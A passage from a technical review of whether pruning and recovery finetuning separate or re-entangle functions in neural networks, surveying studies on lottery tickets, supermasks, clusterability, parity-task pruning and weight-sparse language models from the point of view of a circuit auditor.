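This is good evidence of a return, but the solution the tickets returned to was already sparse. Evci and colleagues did not compare the tickets with a finished dense network. If pruning had changed how the functions were arranged, the tickets would have relearned the changed arrangement. Also, 9.4% disagreement is large for networks of equal accuracy, so "the same solution" does not mean identical behaviour.

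### Networks that share a region but work differently

Blending two networks tests their error, and networks with different internal workings can pass. Suppose a network has three hidden units, h1 = *a*, h2 = *b* and h3 = *a* + *b*, and has to output *a* and *b* separately. The output for *a* reads h1. There are two ways to produce *b*:

- Network A reads h2 directly.
- Network B computes h3 − h1.

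Every blend of networks A and B gives αh2 + (1 − α)(h3 − h1) = *b*, so the error is zero all along the line between them and there is no barrier. But ablating h1 disrupts only *a* in network A and both outputs in network B, so the functions are separate in A and entangled in B.

Pruning and finetuning could turn A into B. If pruning removed h2 but left weights close to zero from h1 and h3 to the output for *b*, finetuning would adjust those weights until that output equaled h3 − h1. The barrier between the dense and finetuned networks would be about zero, even though two separate functions would now share a unit. With the usual loss functions, there is never a loss barrier between two networks that differ only in the weights of a final linear layer.

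Even networks that use different information can share a low-error region if the path between them may curve. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to each photograph in a training set, and the box's position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images relied on the box, and one trained on the plain images did not. The researchers easily found a curved path of low loss between the two networks, but no straight one, even after reordering the neurons to match.

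Lubana and colleagues argue that a barrier on the straight line between two networks shows that they use different mechanisms, once reordered neurons are ruled out. But the absence of a barrier does not show that they use the same mechanisms, as networks A and B illustrate. Lubana and colleagues also define mechanisms by the inputs a network relies on, such as the box or the shape of the object. Two networks could both rely on shape and still divide the work among their neurons differently.

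Their results do give some support to the idea that recovery finetuning returns a network to its original solution. Ordinary finetuning often leaves a network linearly connected to the version it started from, and they found that it can fail to remove a dependence on misleading cues such as the box. If finetuning rarely changes which inputs a model uses, it may often leave the model's internal arrangement unchanged too, but only measurements of individual units can show whether it does.

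### Neurons that kept their concepts

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, made such measurements on ResNet-50. They pruned 20% of the weights per round and rewound the rest to an early point in training. To find out what each unit detected, they used network dissection, a method that compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have labelled as, for example, a dog or a striped texture. A unit counts as interpretable if

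(pixels in both areas) ÷ (pixels in either area) > 0.05

Frankle and Bau found that the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 they examined stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually along with accuracy. They concluded that the pruned weights were as unnecessary for interpretability as for accuracy. They also stressed that pruning did not make the network more interpretable.

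They then checked whether the same units stayed interpretable. After ten rounds of pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network still were, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. Together, these figures imply that roughly 55% of the original interpretable units kept their concept, even though the network had retrained from an early stage.

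This is far more agreement than chance would give, since the labelled images contain a wide range of concepts, but an auditor who kept using the dense network's labels would be wrong about nearly half of the units. Frankle and Bau did not retrain an unpruned network from the same early weights, so some of the label changes may be unrelated to pruning. They also expected that ordinary finetuning might preserve the dense network's concepts better, because it gives the network less freedom to learn new ones.

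Network dissection cannot show whether mixing returned. Its overlap threshold is low. If a unit's active area and a labelled object each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only about 95. A unit can therefore pass for "dog" while also responding to several other things, and it would count as interpretable before and after pruning whether or not it was mixed.

### Masks that make untrained weights work

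A rewound network may start closer to its old solution than its weights suggest, because the mask also carries information. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks from trained networks to the random starting weights and tested the masked networks without further training. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, one network reached nearly 40%. They used the term "supermasks" for masks that beat guessing without training.

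| How Zhou and colleagues made the network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs in ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept weights that ended up large and did not change sign | 80% | 24% |
| As above, with every kept weight set to one fixed size | 86% | 41% |
| Trained the mask and left the weights random | 95.3% | 65.4% |

Their explanation is that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that were moving towards zero during training. Setting such a weight to zero continues that movement, so they say "masking is training". As evidence, networks did worse at most pruning levels when the researchers froze the pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero.

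The effect also appears in single neurons. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pruned a ResNet-18 in eight rounds, resetting the surviving weights to their random starting values each time. More neurons became interpretable as pruning went on, although the only change to the weights was that some were set to zero. The new concepts were simple, such as colours.

Pruning has part of the effect of training, which helps explain why retrained networks return to the original solution. It can also change what a neuron responds to, so a description of the neurons in the dense network may be out of date before finetuning begins.

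### Functions that came back on other neurons

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, May 2026) is the most detailed study of what a lottery ticket preserves. It used small networks like the ones in which Kodama and colleagues erased clauses. Each network has to compute whether a Boolean formula is true. The formula is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are on.

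The network first scrambles its inputs with a matrix C₀, which stands in for the earlier layers of a deep network. A hidden layer with weights W₁ then processes the scrambled inputs. The entries of W₁ look random, but the product

C₁ = W₁C₀

shows how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each original input. Bebchuk and Shavit call this the feature-space view. In it, trained neurons show regular patterns of signs, or codes, across the four inputs of a clause:

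- Neurons that push the answer towards "true" tend to have four positive signs. With a suitable threshold, such a neuron is active only when all four inputs are on.
- Neurons that push towards "false" tend to have one positive and three negative signs. They respond when one input is on without the others, which is evidence against the clause.

One neuron can hold codes for several clauses, so the mixing is visible in C₁.

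Pruning W₁ also changes C₁, though less obviously. Suppose the scrambled inputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and a neuron gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The neuron computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, so it responds almost entirely to x₁. If pruning removes the smaller weight, the neuron computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and responds equally to both. Pruning has mixed the two inputs, and finetuning with a fixed mask cannot separate them again in that neuron. If the network still needs x₁ alone, another neuron has to supply it.

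Bebchuk and Shavit follow one network through the whole procedure, keeping the 25% of W₁ that was largest after training.

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, trained | 0.978 |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 0.725 |
| Mask applied to the starting weights | 0.856 |
| Retrained from the starting weights with the mask fixed | 0.963 |

Always giving the more common answer would score at least 0.5, so the gaps are larger than they may look. The third row shows a supermask effect, in which applying the mask to the starting weights created many codes before any retraining. Retraining then added more codes and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

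Bebchuk and Shavit found that codes from the dense network were consistently more likely to reappear somewhere in the retrained network than on their original neurons. They conclude that a ticket preserves a family of codes but not their positions.

Part of the reason is crowding. After masking, one neuron in the example had a code for a particular clause, and keeping it would have left that neuron with codes for four clauses. During retraining, the code moved to another neuron, leaving the first with three. Across the dense training runs, neurons that already held many codes or near-codes were more likely to lose a promising one. This partly contradicts the idea that functions accumulate on any usable neuron, since training spread codes across neurons, which limited interference. Some sharing remained, though, since three clauses still depended on the same neuron.

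### Recovery without a return

A second experiment by Bebchuk and Shavit includes something close to ordinary recovery finetuning. They trained dense networks with 32 hidden neurons and pruned half of W₁, choosing weights by the estimated damage from removing each one. They then either continued training from the trained values or rewound the weights to their values at the start of training. The last column gives the share of the dense network's codes that were present on the same neuron.

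| Network | Accuracy | Number of codes | Dense codes on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.771 | 105.5 | 100% |
| Pruned | 0.761 | 112.1 | 62.6% |
| Pruned and finetuned | 0.790 | 118.6 | 60.8% |
| Pruned, rewound and retrained | 0.767 | 106.9 | 52.8% |
| Random mask, trained from the start | 0.736 | 97.8 | 20.0% |

The rewound networks recovered far more of the old layout than networks with random masks did, which supports the idea of a return to the original solution. The finetuned networks kept even more of it, as Frankle and Bau had expected for image classifiers. Finetuning raised their accuracy above the dense network's level, but it did not restore the part of the layout that pruning had displaced. The share of codes on their old neurons was 62.6% before finetuning and 60.8% after, a difference within the variation between runs.

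These figures also imply that about 54 of the finetuned networks' 119 codes, or 45%, were in places where the dense network did not have them. Most of these had probably appeared during pruning, since the same calculation gives about 46 out of 112 before finetuning. In this experiment, finetuning largely did not undo pruning's changes to the layout.

Sharing hardly changed. Dividing the number of codes by the 32 neurons gives an average of 3.3 per neuron in the dense networks, 3.5 after pruning and 3.7 after finetuning. The increase is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, but there is no sign that the functions separated.

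Pruning reduced these networks' accuracy by only one percentage point, so finetuning had little accuracy to recover. The codes also describe patterns in the weights, and Bebchuk and Shavit did not ablate neurons to check which clauses depended on them. They acknowledge that their result is far from real models, comparing it to a cancer drug that has so far worked only in mice. They tested networks with up to 256 hidden neurons and do not expect the same codes to appear in other architectures.

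### What a return would mean for a circuit map

If finetuning restored the original solution, an auditor could keep using a map of the dense model. But pruning would then have only reduced the number of connections to trace, and the computation would be no less entangled.

If only the function returns, the map becomes wrong. Lo and colleagues reported something similar in a language model, where place names seemed to move to other layers. An auditor who mapped the Boolean network after masking but before retraining would have assigned the fourth clause to the first neuron, which still held its code. Retraining moved that code to another neuron, so ablating the first neuron afterward would disrupt only the three clauses it still served.

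## The view that pruning never separated the functions

Recovery finetuning can bring mixing back only if pruning removed it. On the third view, pruning never removed it, so most of the mixing an auditor later finds comes from the original model.

### Ranking weights without regard to function

The argument starts from how pruning methods choose weights. Magnitude pruning and Wanda both estimate how much removing a weight would harm the model overall, and that total combines the harm to every function. Suppose functions A and B count equally in the loss, and pruning has to remove one of two weights:

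| Weight | Rise in A's loss if removed | Rise in B's loss if removed | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by both functions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Used only by A | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |

Pruning removes the specialised weight, although A depends on it more than on the shared weight. Pruning would still remove it with a more accurate estimate of the loss, because the shared weight is more valuable overall.

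Pruning could still separate functions by chance if it cut every connection between one function and a shared neuron, but this is unlikely in a wide network. If a function connects to a neuron through 10 weights and pruning removes 90% of all weights at random, the chance of losing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 100 weights, it is about 1 in 38,000. Real pruning isn't random, but if the pruning rule ignores function, there is no particular reason to expect it to remove one function's weights together.

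Magnitude may not even be a good guide to what helps the model overall. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, studied this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They rewrote a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million "virtual weights". Each gives the direct effect of one readable component on another, such as the effect of the current token (a word or piece of a word) on the score of a possible next token. All these effects pass through a channel only 256 numbers wide, which thousands of tokens and features share. Some virtual weights are therefore side effects of this sharing, and the researchers call them interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

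They scored the virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here *a* contains the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability *p*. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it only raises the score of a very improbable token.

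The largest weight from the token "IN" to a next token, for example, favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect was harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at all magnitudes. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing as many by magnitude did far more damage.

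This is only indirect evidence about magnitude pruning, because a virtual weight is a product of several of the model's matrices and pruning cannot remove it alone. In some cases, such as a feature for Chinese text, the large virtual weights were the useful ones. More relevantly, a single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so even an accurate average over all text does not show which functions a weight serves.

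### Measuring how well the wiring splits

If pruning doesn't sort a network by function, its wiring might still fall into separate groups. The usual test treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the line between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that joins them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how badly a division into groups X₁ to X_k breaks up the graph:

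n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) ÷ vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group *i*. vol(X_i) is the total connection strength of each neuron in the group, added together, which counts connections inside the group twice. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leaves it.

Of the two wirings for closing quotes and brackets, the one with a separate hidden unit for each function splits into two groups with an n-cut of 0. In the other, both functions use hidden unit 1. If one group contains that unit and the quote input and output, and the other contains the bracket input and output, two connections of strength 1 cross between them. The groups' volumes are 6 and 2, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/2 = 1.33. No division of this wiring into two groups has an n-cut below 1.14.

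Finding the best division of a large network is too hard, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering. They put the connection strengths in a matrix A and each neuron's total connection strength in a diagonal matrix D, then compute D⁻¹(D − A). The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar values to strongly connected neurons. Using *k* of these eigenvectors gives each neuron *k* coordinates, and the standard k-means method then groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

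Sparsity alone makes a network easier to split into clusters, so researchers also shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled copies in the same way and compare their n-cuts with the original's. If the original's n-cut is lower, the network has structure that its sparsity and distribution of weight sizes do not explain.

### Pruned networks that were easier to split but far from separate

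In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied this test to image classifiers, mostly multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They trained the networks normally, then gradually pruned them to 90% sparsity while training continued. The table gives average n-cuts for 12 groups. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and VGG is a larger convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image.

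| Network and training images | Before pruning | Its shuffled copies | After pruning | Its shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Perceptron with dropout, digits | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG with dropout, photographs | 8.84 | 8.28 | 6.34 | 7.98 |

The pruned perceptrons were easier to split than all 50 of their shuffled copies. But their n-cut of 8.88 across 12 groups averages 0.74 per group, so about three quarters of a typical group's connection strength still went to other groups. Sparsity also explains most of the improvement, because the perceptrons' n-cut fell by 1.14 during pruning and their shuffled copies' fell by 0.98.

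An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its pruned perceptrons as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its authors have since marked it as superseded. They divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained on digits and one of the ten trained on small photographs.

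Some of the 2021 results count against the third view. The VGG trained with dropout was harder to split than its shuffled copies before pruning and much easier afterwards. This suggests that pruning, or the training that went with it, organised the network's connections. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights of pruned perceptrons, which kept the pattern of connections. These copies were easier to split than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had tended to remove connections between groups. Pruning can do this without using any information about function if training has already made the weights between groups small.

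The effect seems to require learning. Perceptrons trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no easier to split after pruning than their shuffled copies. When the researchers cut the number of random images to 3,000, perceptrons without dropout memorised them and were easier to split than their shuffled copies.

It is less clear that the groups correspond to functions. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task that lets a network process each half separately. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. The gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04, when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. This suggests that separate processing has some effect on the wiring. But networks trained on a mixture of digits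 and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone. If each kind of image had its own group of neurons, the networks trained on the mixture should have been the easiest to split.

The 2020 version also switched off groups of neurons, one layer at a time, in a network trained on images of clothing. Losing some groups lowered accuracy more than losing any of 100 random sets of the same size, but losing many of the groups had little effect. The test measured only overall accuracy, so it shows that some groups were important, but not that they served different functions. Weights can become more modular without the circuits doing so, as in Zhang's classifiers.

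### Finding the weights that each function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, measured functional modularity. They froze a trained network and learned a mask over its weights for one of its functions. Each weight began with a 0.9 probability of being kept. Training adjusted these probabilities to preserve the chosen function, while a penalty pushed them down, so only the weights that the function needs should survive. Comparing the masks for two functions shows which weights the functions share.

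In one test, a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. The researchers concluded that training has some tendency to separate functions, but warned that the separation might be too weak to stop changes in one function from disturbing the other. They also applied the mask for one operation while instructing the network to perform the other. Simple feedforward networks tended to carry out the operation the mask was made for. Recurrent networks, which process their input in steps, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more intertwined.

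In another test, the networks added two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. They shared few weights between the pairs, although sharing would have been efficient because the operation was the same. Removing every weight that a recurrent network needed for one pair cut its accuracy on that pair to 2% and left its accuracy on the other at 100%. In feedforward networks, the accuracies were 20% and 94%. Whether functions shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were.

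Csordás and colleagues also found weights that served a single class in image classifiers. They learned a mask on nine of ten classes, which removed the weights that only the tenth class needed. Accuracy fell sharply for that class and only slightly for the others. Without the airplane-specific weights, the network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The remaining weights therefore seem to carry features that several classes share.

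These results weaken the third view, because they show that functions can be partly separate in a dense network before pruning. Pruning might then preserve some of that separation along with the mixing. But Csordás and colleagues chose each mask to preserve one function, while ordinary pruning uses one mask for all functions. They also did not prune networks to make them smaller and then finetune them.

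Functions that use separate weights can also share a neuron. In the shared wiring for quotes and brackets, the quote function uses one weight into unit 1 and one out of it, and the bracket function uses two different weights. Their masks would not overlap, yet ablating unit 1 disables both functions. Csordás and colleagues preferred to compare weights because a neuron can act as a wire that carries different signals at different times. This makes sense for studying how a network learns, but an auditor who wants to switch off one function by ablating neurons also needs the neurons to be separate.

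One of their experiments fits better with the view that finetuning rebuilds mixing. They trained a network on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and froze the weights that each task used before starting the next. The later layers could have served every task, but tasks shared few weights until the unfrozen weights ran out. This matches the capacity argument, under which heavier pruning should lead to more sharing.

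### Two parity tasks in one network

The most direct evidence for inherited mixing comes from *On the creation of narrow AI*, which Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark released in May 2025. They wanted to turn a general model into a smaller one that kept a chosen skill and lost the others. Pruning can do this cleanly only if the skills use different parts of the model.

They designed a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In the version they pruned, each input had 6 control bits and 18 task bits. Each control bit was assigned three task bits of its own, and the network had to give the parity of all the task bits whose control bits were on. For example:

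| Control bit that is on | Its three task bits | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

There are six ones in total, so the correct answer is 0. This is an example of the subtask {0,1,2}. A network can solve it by finding the parity of each group of three and then combining the results.

The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on {0}, {1}, {2} and {0,1,2}, and also on {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. These two families use different task bits, so a network could handle them with separate neurons. They then tried to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}. They scored each neuron by

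s = | average loss on {0,1,2} with the neuron − average loss without it |

and removed neurons from the lowest score upwards.

Pruning by a score that depends only on the wanted subtask should separate functions better than ordinary pruning does. A neuron that served only {3,4,5} should have scored close to zero and been among the first pruned. But scoring the neurons on every subtask showed that some had high scores for both families.

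Pruning quickly lowered accuracy on {0,1,2}. The researchers then finetuned the networks on that subtask for 1,000 steps, with the pruned neurons either deleted or held at zero, and this restored accuracy at higher sparsities. At the heaviest pruning from which {0,1,2} could still recover to 98% accuracy, {3,4,5} could often partly recover too.

The result varied a lot between networks. Michaud and colleagues tested five widths with five random seeds each, which set details such as the starting weights. In some networks, the two families were separate enough that pruning for {0,1,2} permanently removed {3,4,5}. Networks with the same design and training task can therefore differ in how mixed their functions are before pruning.

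### Whether the mixing was inherited or rebuilt

The case for inherited mixing rests on how little the networks were finetuned. Finetuning lasted 1,000 steps of 5,000 examples each, or 5 million examples in total. In a separate experiment on a harder 16-bit version of the task, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 new networks only on examples with all the control bits on. None learned the task within 2 billion examples. When they added examples with a single control bit on, 27 of 40 succeeded. They therefore argue that 1,000 steps are too few to learn the combined task from scratch, and that any recovery must rely on mechanisms that survived pruning.

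The subtask {3,4,5} involves nine bits, so the failures on 16 bits probably overstate how hard it is to learn. A pruned network of the same size that had never learned {3,4,5} would be a better comparison. Michaud and colleagues do not say which examples they used to test whether {3,4,5} could recover. If they finetuned only on {0,1,2}, the return of {3,4,5} would be strong evidence that the two subtasks still shared parts. If they used examples of {3,4,5}, the result shows only that enough of it remained to speed up relearning.

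The neurons that survive pruning aren't necessarily shared by both subtasks. The pruning score uses the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that interferes with {0,1,2} can score as highly as one that helps. Pruning might therefore have kept some neurons that {3,4,5} needed and {0,1,2} did not. Ablating neurons after recovery would show whether both subtasks depended on the same ones, but Michaud and colleagues measured only accuracy at that stage.

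The recovered subtask may also combine parts that survived pruning with parts that finetuning rebuilt. Suppose pruning left the neurons that compute the three-bit parities for controls 3, 4 and 5 but damaged the neurons that combine them. Accuracy on {3,4,5} would fall to chance, and a circuit search would find no working function, yet finetuning could repair the combination quickly. Any sharing among the early neurons would then be inherited from before pruning, while sharing in the repaired part could be rebuilt or new. The 1,000-step limit makes it unlikely that finetuning created the whole function, but finetuning could still have rebuilt sharing in the final stages of the computation.

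### Training one function to leave the shared neurons

Michaud and colleagues then gave the unpruned networks extra training to make them easier to prune. They trained for 10,000 steps on {0,1,2} alone and added a group lasso penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on {0,1,2} + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Each group *g* contains one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias, θ_i is one of those parameters, and λ is 0.001. The penalty adds up the Euclidean norms of the groups, which favours using fewer neurons. Two weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they belong to the same neuron and 7 if they belong to different ones. The pull towards zero also doesn't weaken as a neuron's weights shrink, so all the parameters of a neuron that contributes nothing to the task can reach exactly zero.

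After this training, the connections were visibly sparser and {0,1,2} survived heavier pruning. The subtask {3,4,5} could not be recovered at any sparsity.

This shows that keeping {0,1,2} did not require keeping the remaining {3,4,5} machinery. But the method erased one function rather than separating two that both still worked. The new loss did not reward {3,4,5}, so training could overwrite it. Michaud and colleagues compared the networks with their original versions, not with networks trained for the same 10,000 steps without the penalty, so the extra training may partly explain why {3,4,5} was lost.

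An auditor usually wants a model to keep all its functions and use different parts for each. Group lasso might not help with that, because even if the training data included both families, the penalty would still favour using fewer neurons, and sharing neurons between functions is one way to use fewer. Other methods reward separation more directly, including a penalty that Filan and colleagues used to make networks easier to split.

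### Random pruning in a language model

The same researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. Ablating every neuron separately would have taken too much compute, so they estimated the effect of removing it from the slope of the loss:

estimated score = | Σ_{i in g} (∂L/∂θ_i) × (−θ_i) |

They compared attribution pruning, which removes the parts with the lowest scores, with removing parts at random. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of the residual stream, which carries information between the model's layers.

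Attribution pruning did less damage than random pruning at first, but the advantage disappeared during finetuning. After 5,365 steps, the model pruned by attribution matched the original model's loss on Python, about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

If a distinct set of neurons handled Python, random pruning should have removed about half of them and left the model at a disadvantage. Michaud and colleagues take the result as a sign that Python skills are spread across the model, which fits the third view. The scores may also have been too inaccurate to find the right parts. They correlated fairly well with the true effect of ablation for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for dimensions of the residual stream (0.05).

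The result also fits the view that finetuning rebuilds computation. More than 5,000 steps gave the model much more opportunity to reorganise than the parity networks had, and both pruned models could have reached the same loss by rebuilding the computation that pruning removed. Michaud and colleagues measured only the loss on Python, so they could not tell whether Python still shared neurons with the model's other skills. But random pruning cannot sort neurons by function, so a full recovery of accuracy is not evidence that pruning kept the right neurons.

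## Whether sparsity built in during training differs from sparsity cut in afterwards

Pruning removes connections from a network that has already learned its functions. A network can also be sparse during training, so that its functions have to develop within a small number of connections. If pruned models are entangled because they inherited entanglement from a dense model, a model trained sparse should be less entangled. If recovery finetuning rebuilds entanglement, it should be able to entangle the sparsely trained model too. If finetuning returns a model to its original solution, the sparsely trained model should keep its layout, since that is its original solution.

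### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, trained language models of this kind on Python code and published the results in November 2025. After every step of the optimiser, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. This is magnitude pruning, but repeated at every training step instead of applied once at the end. Here is one such step for four weights, of which the model may keep two:

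| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| After the optimiser's update | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.88 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The number of nonzero weights stays the same, but their positions can change. A zeroed weight starts from zero again at every step, so it can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight. This is possible because the optimiser keeps tracking gradients for the zeroed weights. The researchers suspect that their method still doesn't try alternative positions as efficiently as it could.

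Training starts with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The procedure resembles the gradual pruning that Filan and colleagues used, but it leaves a much smaller share of the weights nonzero, and the model then usually trains for a long time at its final sparsity.

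Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, so spreading a concept over many channels uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. It is less obvious why the limit should stop two functions from sharing a neuron. In the example with quotes and brackets, the separate wiring and the shared wiring both have four nonzero weights, so a limit on nonzero weights favours neither. But the shared wiring fails when both inputs are on, and the separate wiring needs only one more neuron. If weights are scarce and neurons are plentiful, training should tend to produce the separate wiring.

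Consistent with this explanation, Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider without allowing it more nonzero weights improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller. Some pruning methods instead remove neurons, which makes the model narrower.

### Extracting circuits with a learned mask

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. They gave every node *i* a number τ_i and kept the node only if τ_i was positive. Otherwise they froze its activation at its average over the training text. They then adjusted these numbers to minimise

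task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where *c* sets how much a small circuit is worth compared with an accurate one. The choice between keeping and freezing a node is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no direction. They therefore used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place when calculating gradients. Afterwards they adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit's task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The size of a circuit is the number of edges between its nodes.

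At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's across a range of target task losses. Ablating only the circuit's nodes also sharply reduced performance.

These numbers measure circuit size, and small circuits can still overlap. Two tasks with 12-node circuits might share no nodes or all 12. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other work, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models. Critics have also questioned whether a mask trained this way always finds the computation the model uses, as in the February 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

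### From closing strings to counting brackets

In the string-closing circuit, an attention head finds the opening quote mark and copies its type to the end of the string. To find the mark, the head compares a query from the end of the string with a key from each earlier position. The neuron that detects quote marks supplies the key. The query seemed to be the same for every input, but replacing it with a constant across all the training text raised the loss about a sixth as much as removing the signal altogether. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good but not perfect simplification.

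The task uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network, and the other 32 may be used for other behaviours. On ordinary code, only some of the circuit's nodes responded to exactly one thing.

Other circuits were less tidy, including the one that decides whether to close one list or two. It detects open brackets, averages the detector's value over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. Still, the researchers correctly predicted from this explanation that a long nested list would dilute the average and cause an error. The error occurred both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that sparse training may reveal an algorithm that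 dense models also use, rather than produce an unrelated one.

### The price of trained-in sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit this format. On the H100 chip, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

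They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as a challenge a year later. An auditor of a large model is therefore much more likely to receive a pruned model than one that was sparse from the start.

### Timing and amount of sparsity

The 16-fold difference is between a sparse model and an unpruned dense one. To isolate the effect of when sparsity is introduced, researchers would need a third model trained densely, pruned to the same number of nonzero weights as the sparse model, and then finetuned under a fixed mask.

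Zhang studied something like that third model, and pruning made its weights more modular but not its circuits. The difference between the two results could come from the amount of sparsity as easily as from its timing, so together they don't show that sparsity simplifies circuits only when a model learns with it. Zhang used image classifiers, at sparsities such as 70%. A neuron with 1,000 inputs keeps about 300 of them at 70% sparsity and about one at 99.9%.

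*Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) compares finetuning after sparse pretraining with finetuning after one-shot pruning of a finished model. Both kinds of model come from one family of language models and stay sparse during finetuning. The paper reports that sparsely pretrained models often need only one finetuning run. The work aimed to save compute, but extracting circuits from both kinds of model would provide the missing comparison of how entangled their computation is.

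### Rewarding sparse or modular wiring

Training can also build in sparsity without limiting the number of weights. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers to do five calculations on the same pair of numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). They added a penalty on the size of individual weights to the training loss, whereas the group lasso penalty in the parity experiments acted on whole neurons.

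The researchers turned off each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected, then scored how concentrated the important weights' influence was on a single calculation. In the deepest hidden-layer weight matrix they tracked, the median score was 0.277 for networks trained without a penalty and 0.883 for those trained with a strong one. The weights nearest the input were still widely shared between calculations. When the researchers kept only the weights that mattered for one calculation, the networks trained with the penalty still did that calculation well but did worse at the others.

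This is evidence about separation as well as size, and it supports the idea that functions develop differently under pressure for sparsity. But each calculation had its own output units. Csordás and colleagues found that the location of inputs and outputs strongly affects which functions share weights, so the separation near the output may partly reflect the design of the task. The scores also apply to weights, not neurons, and two functions can use different weights of the same neuron.

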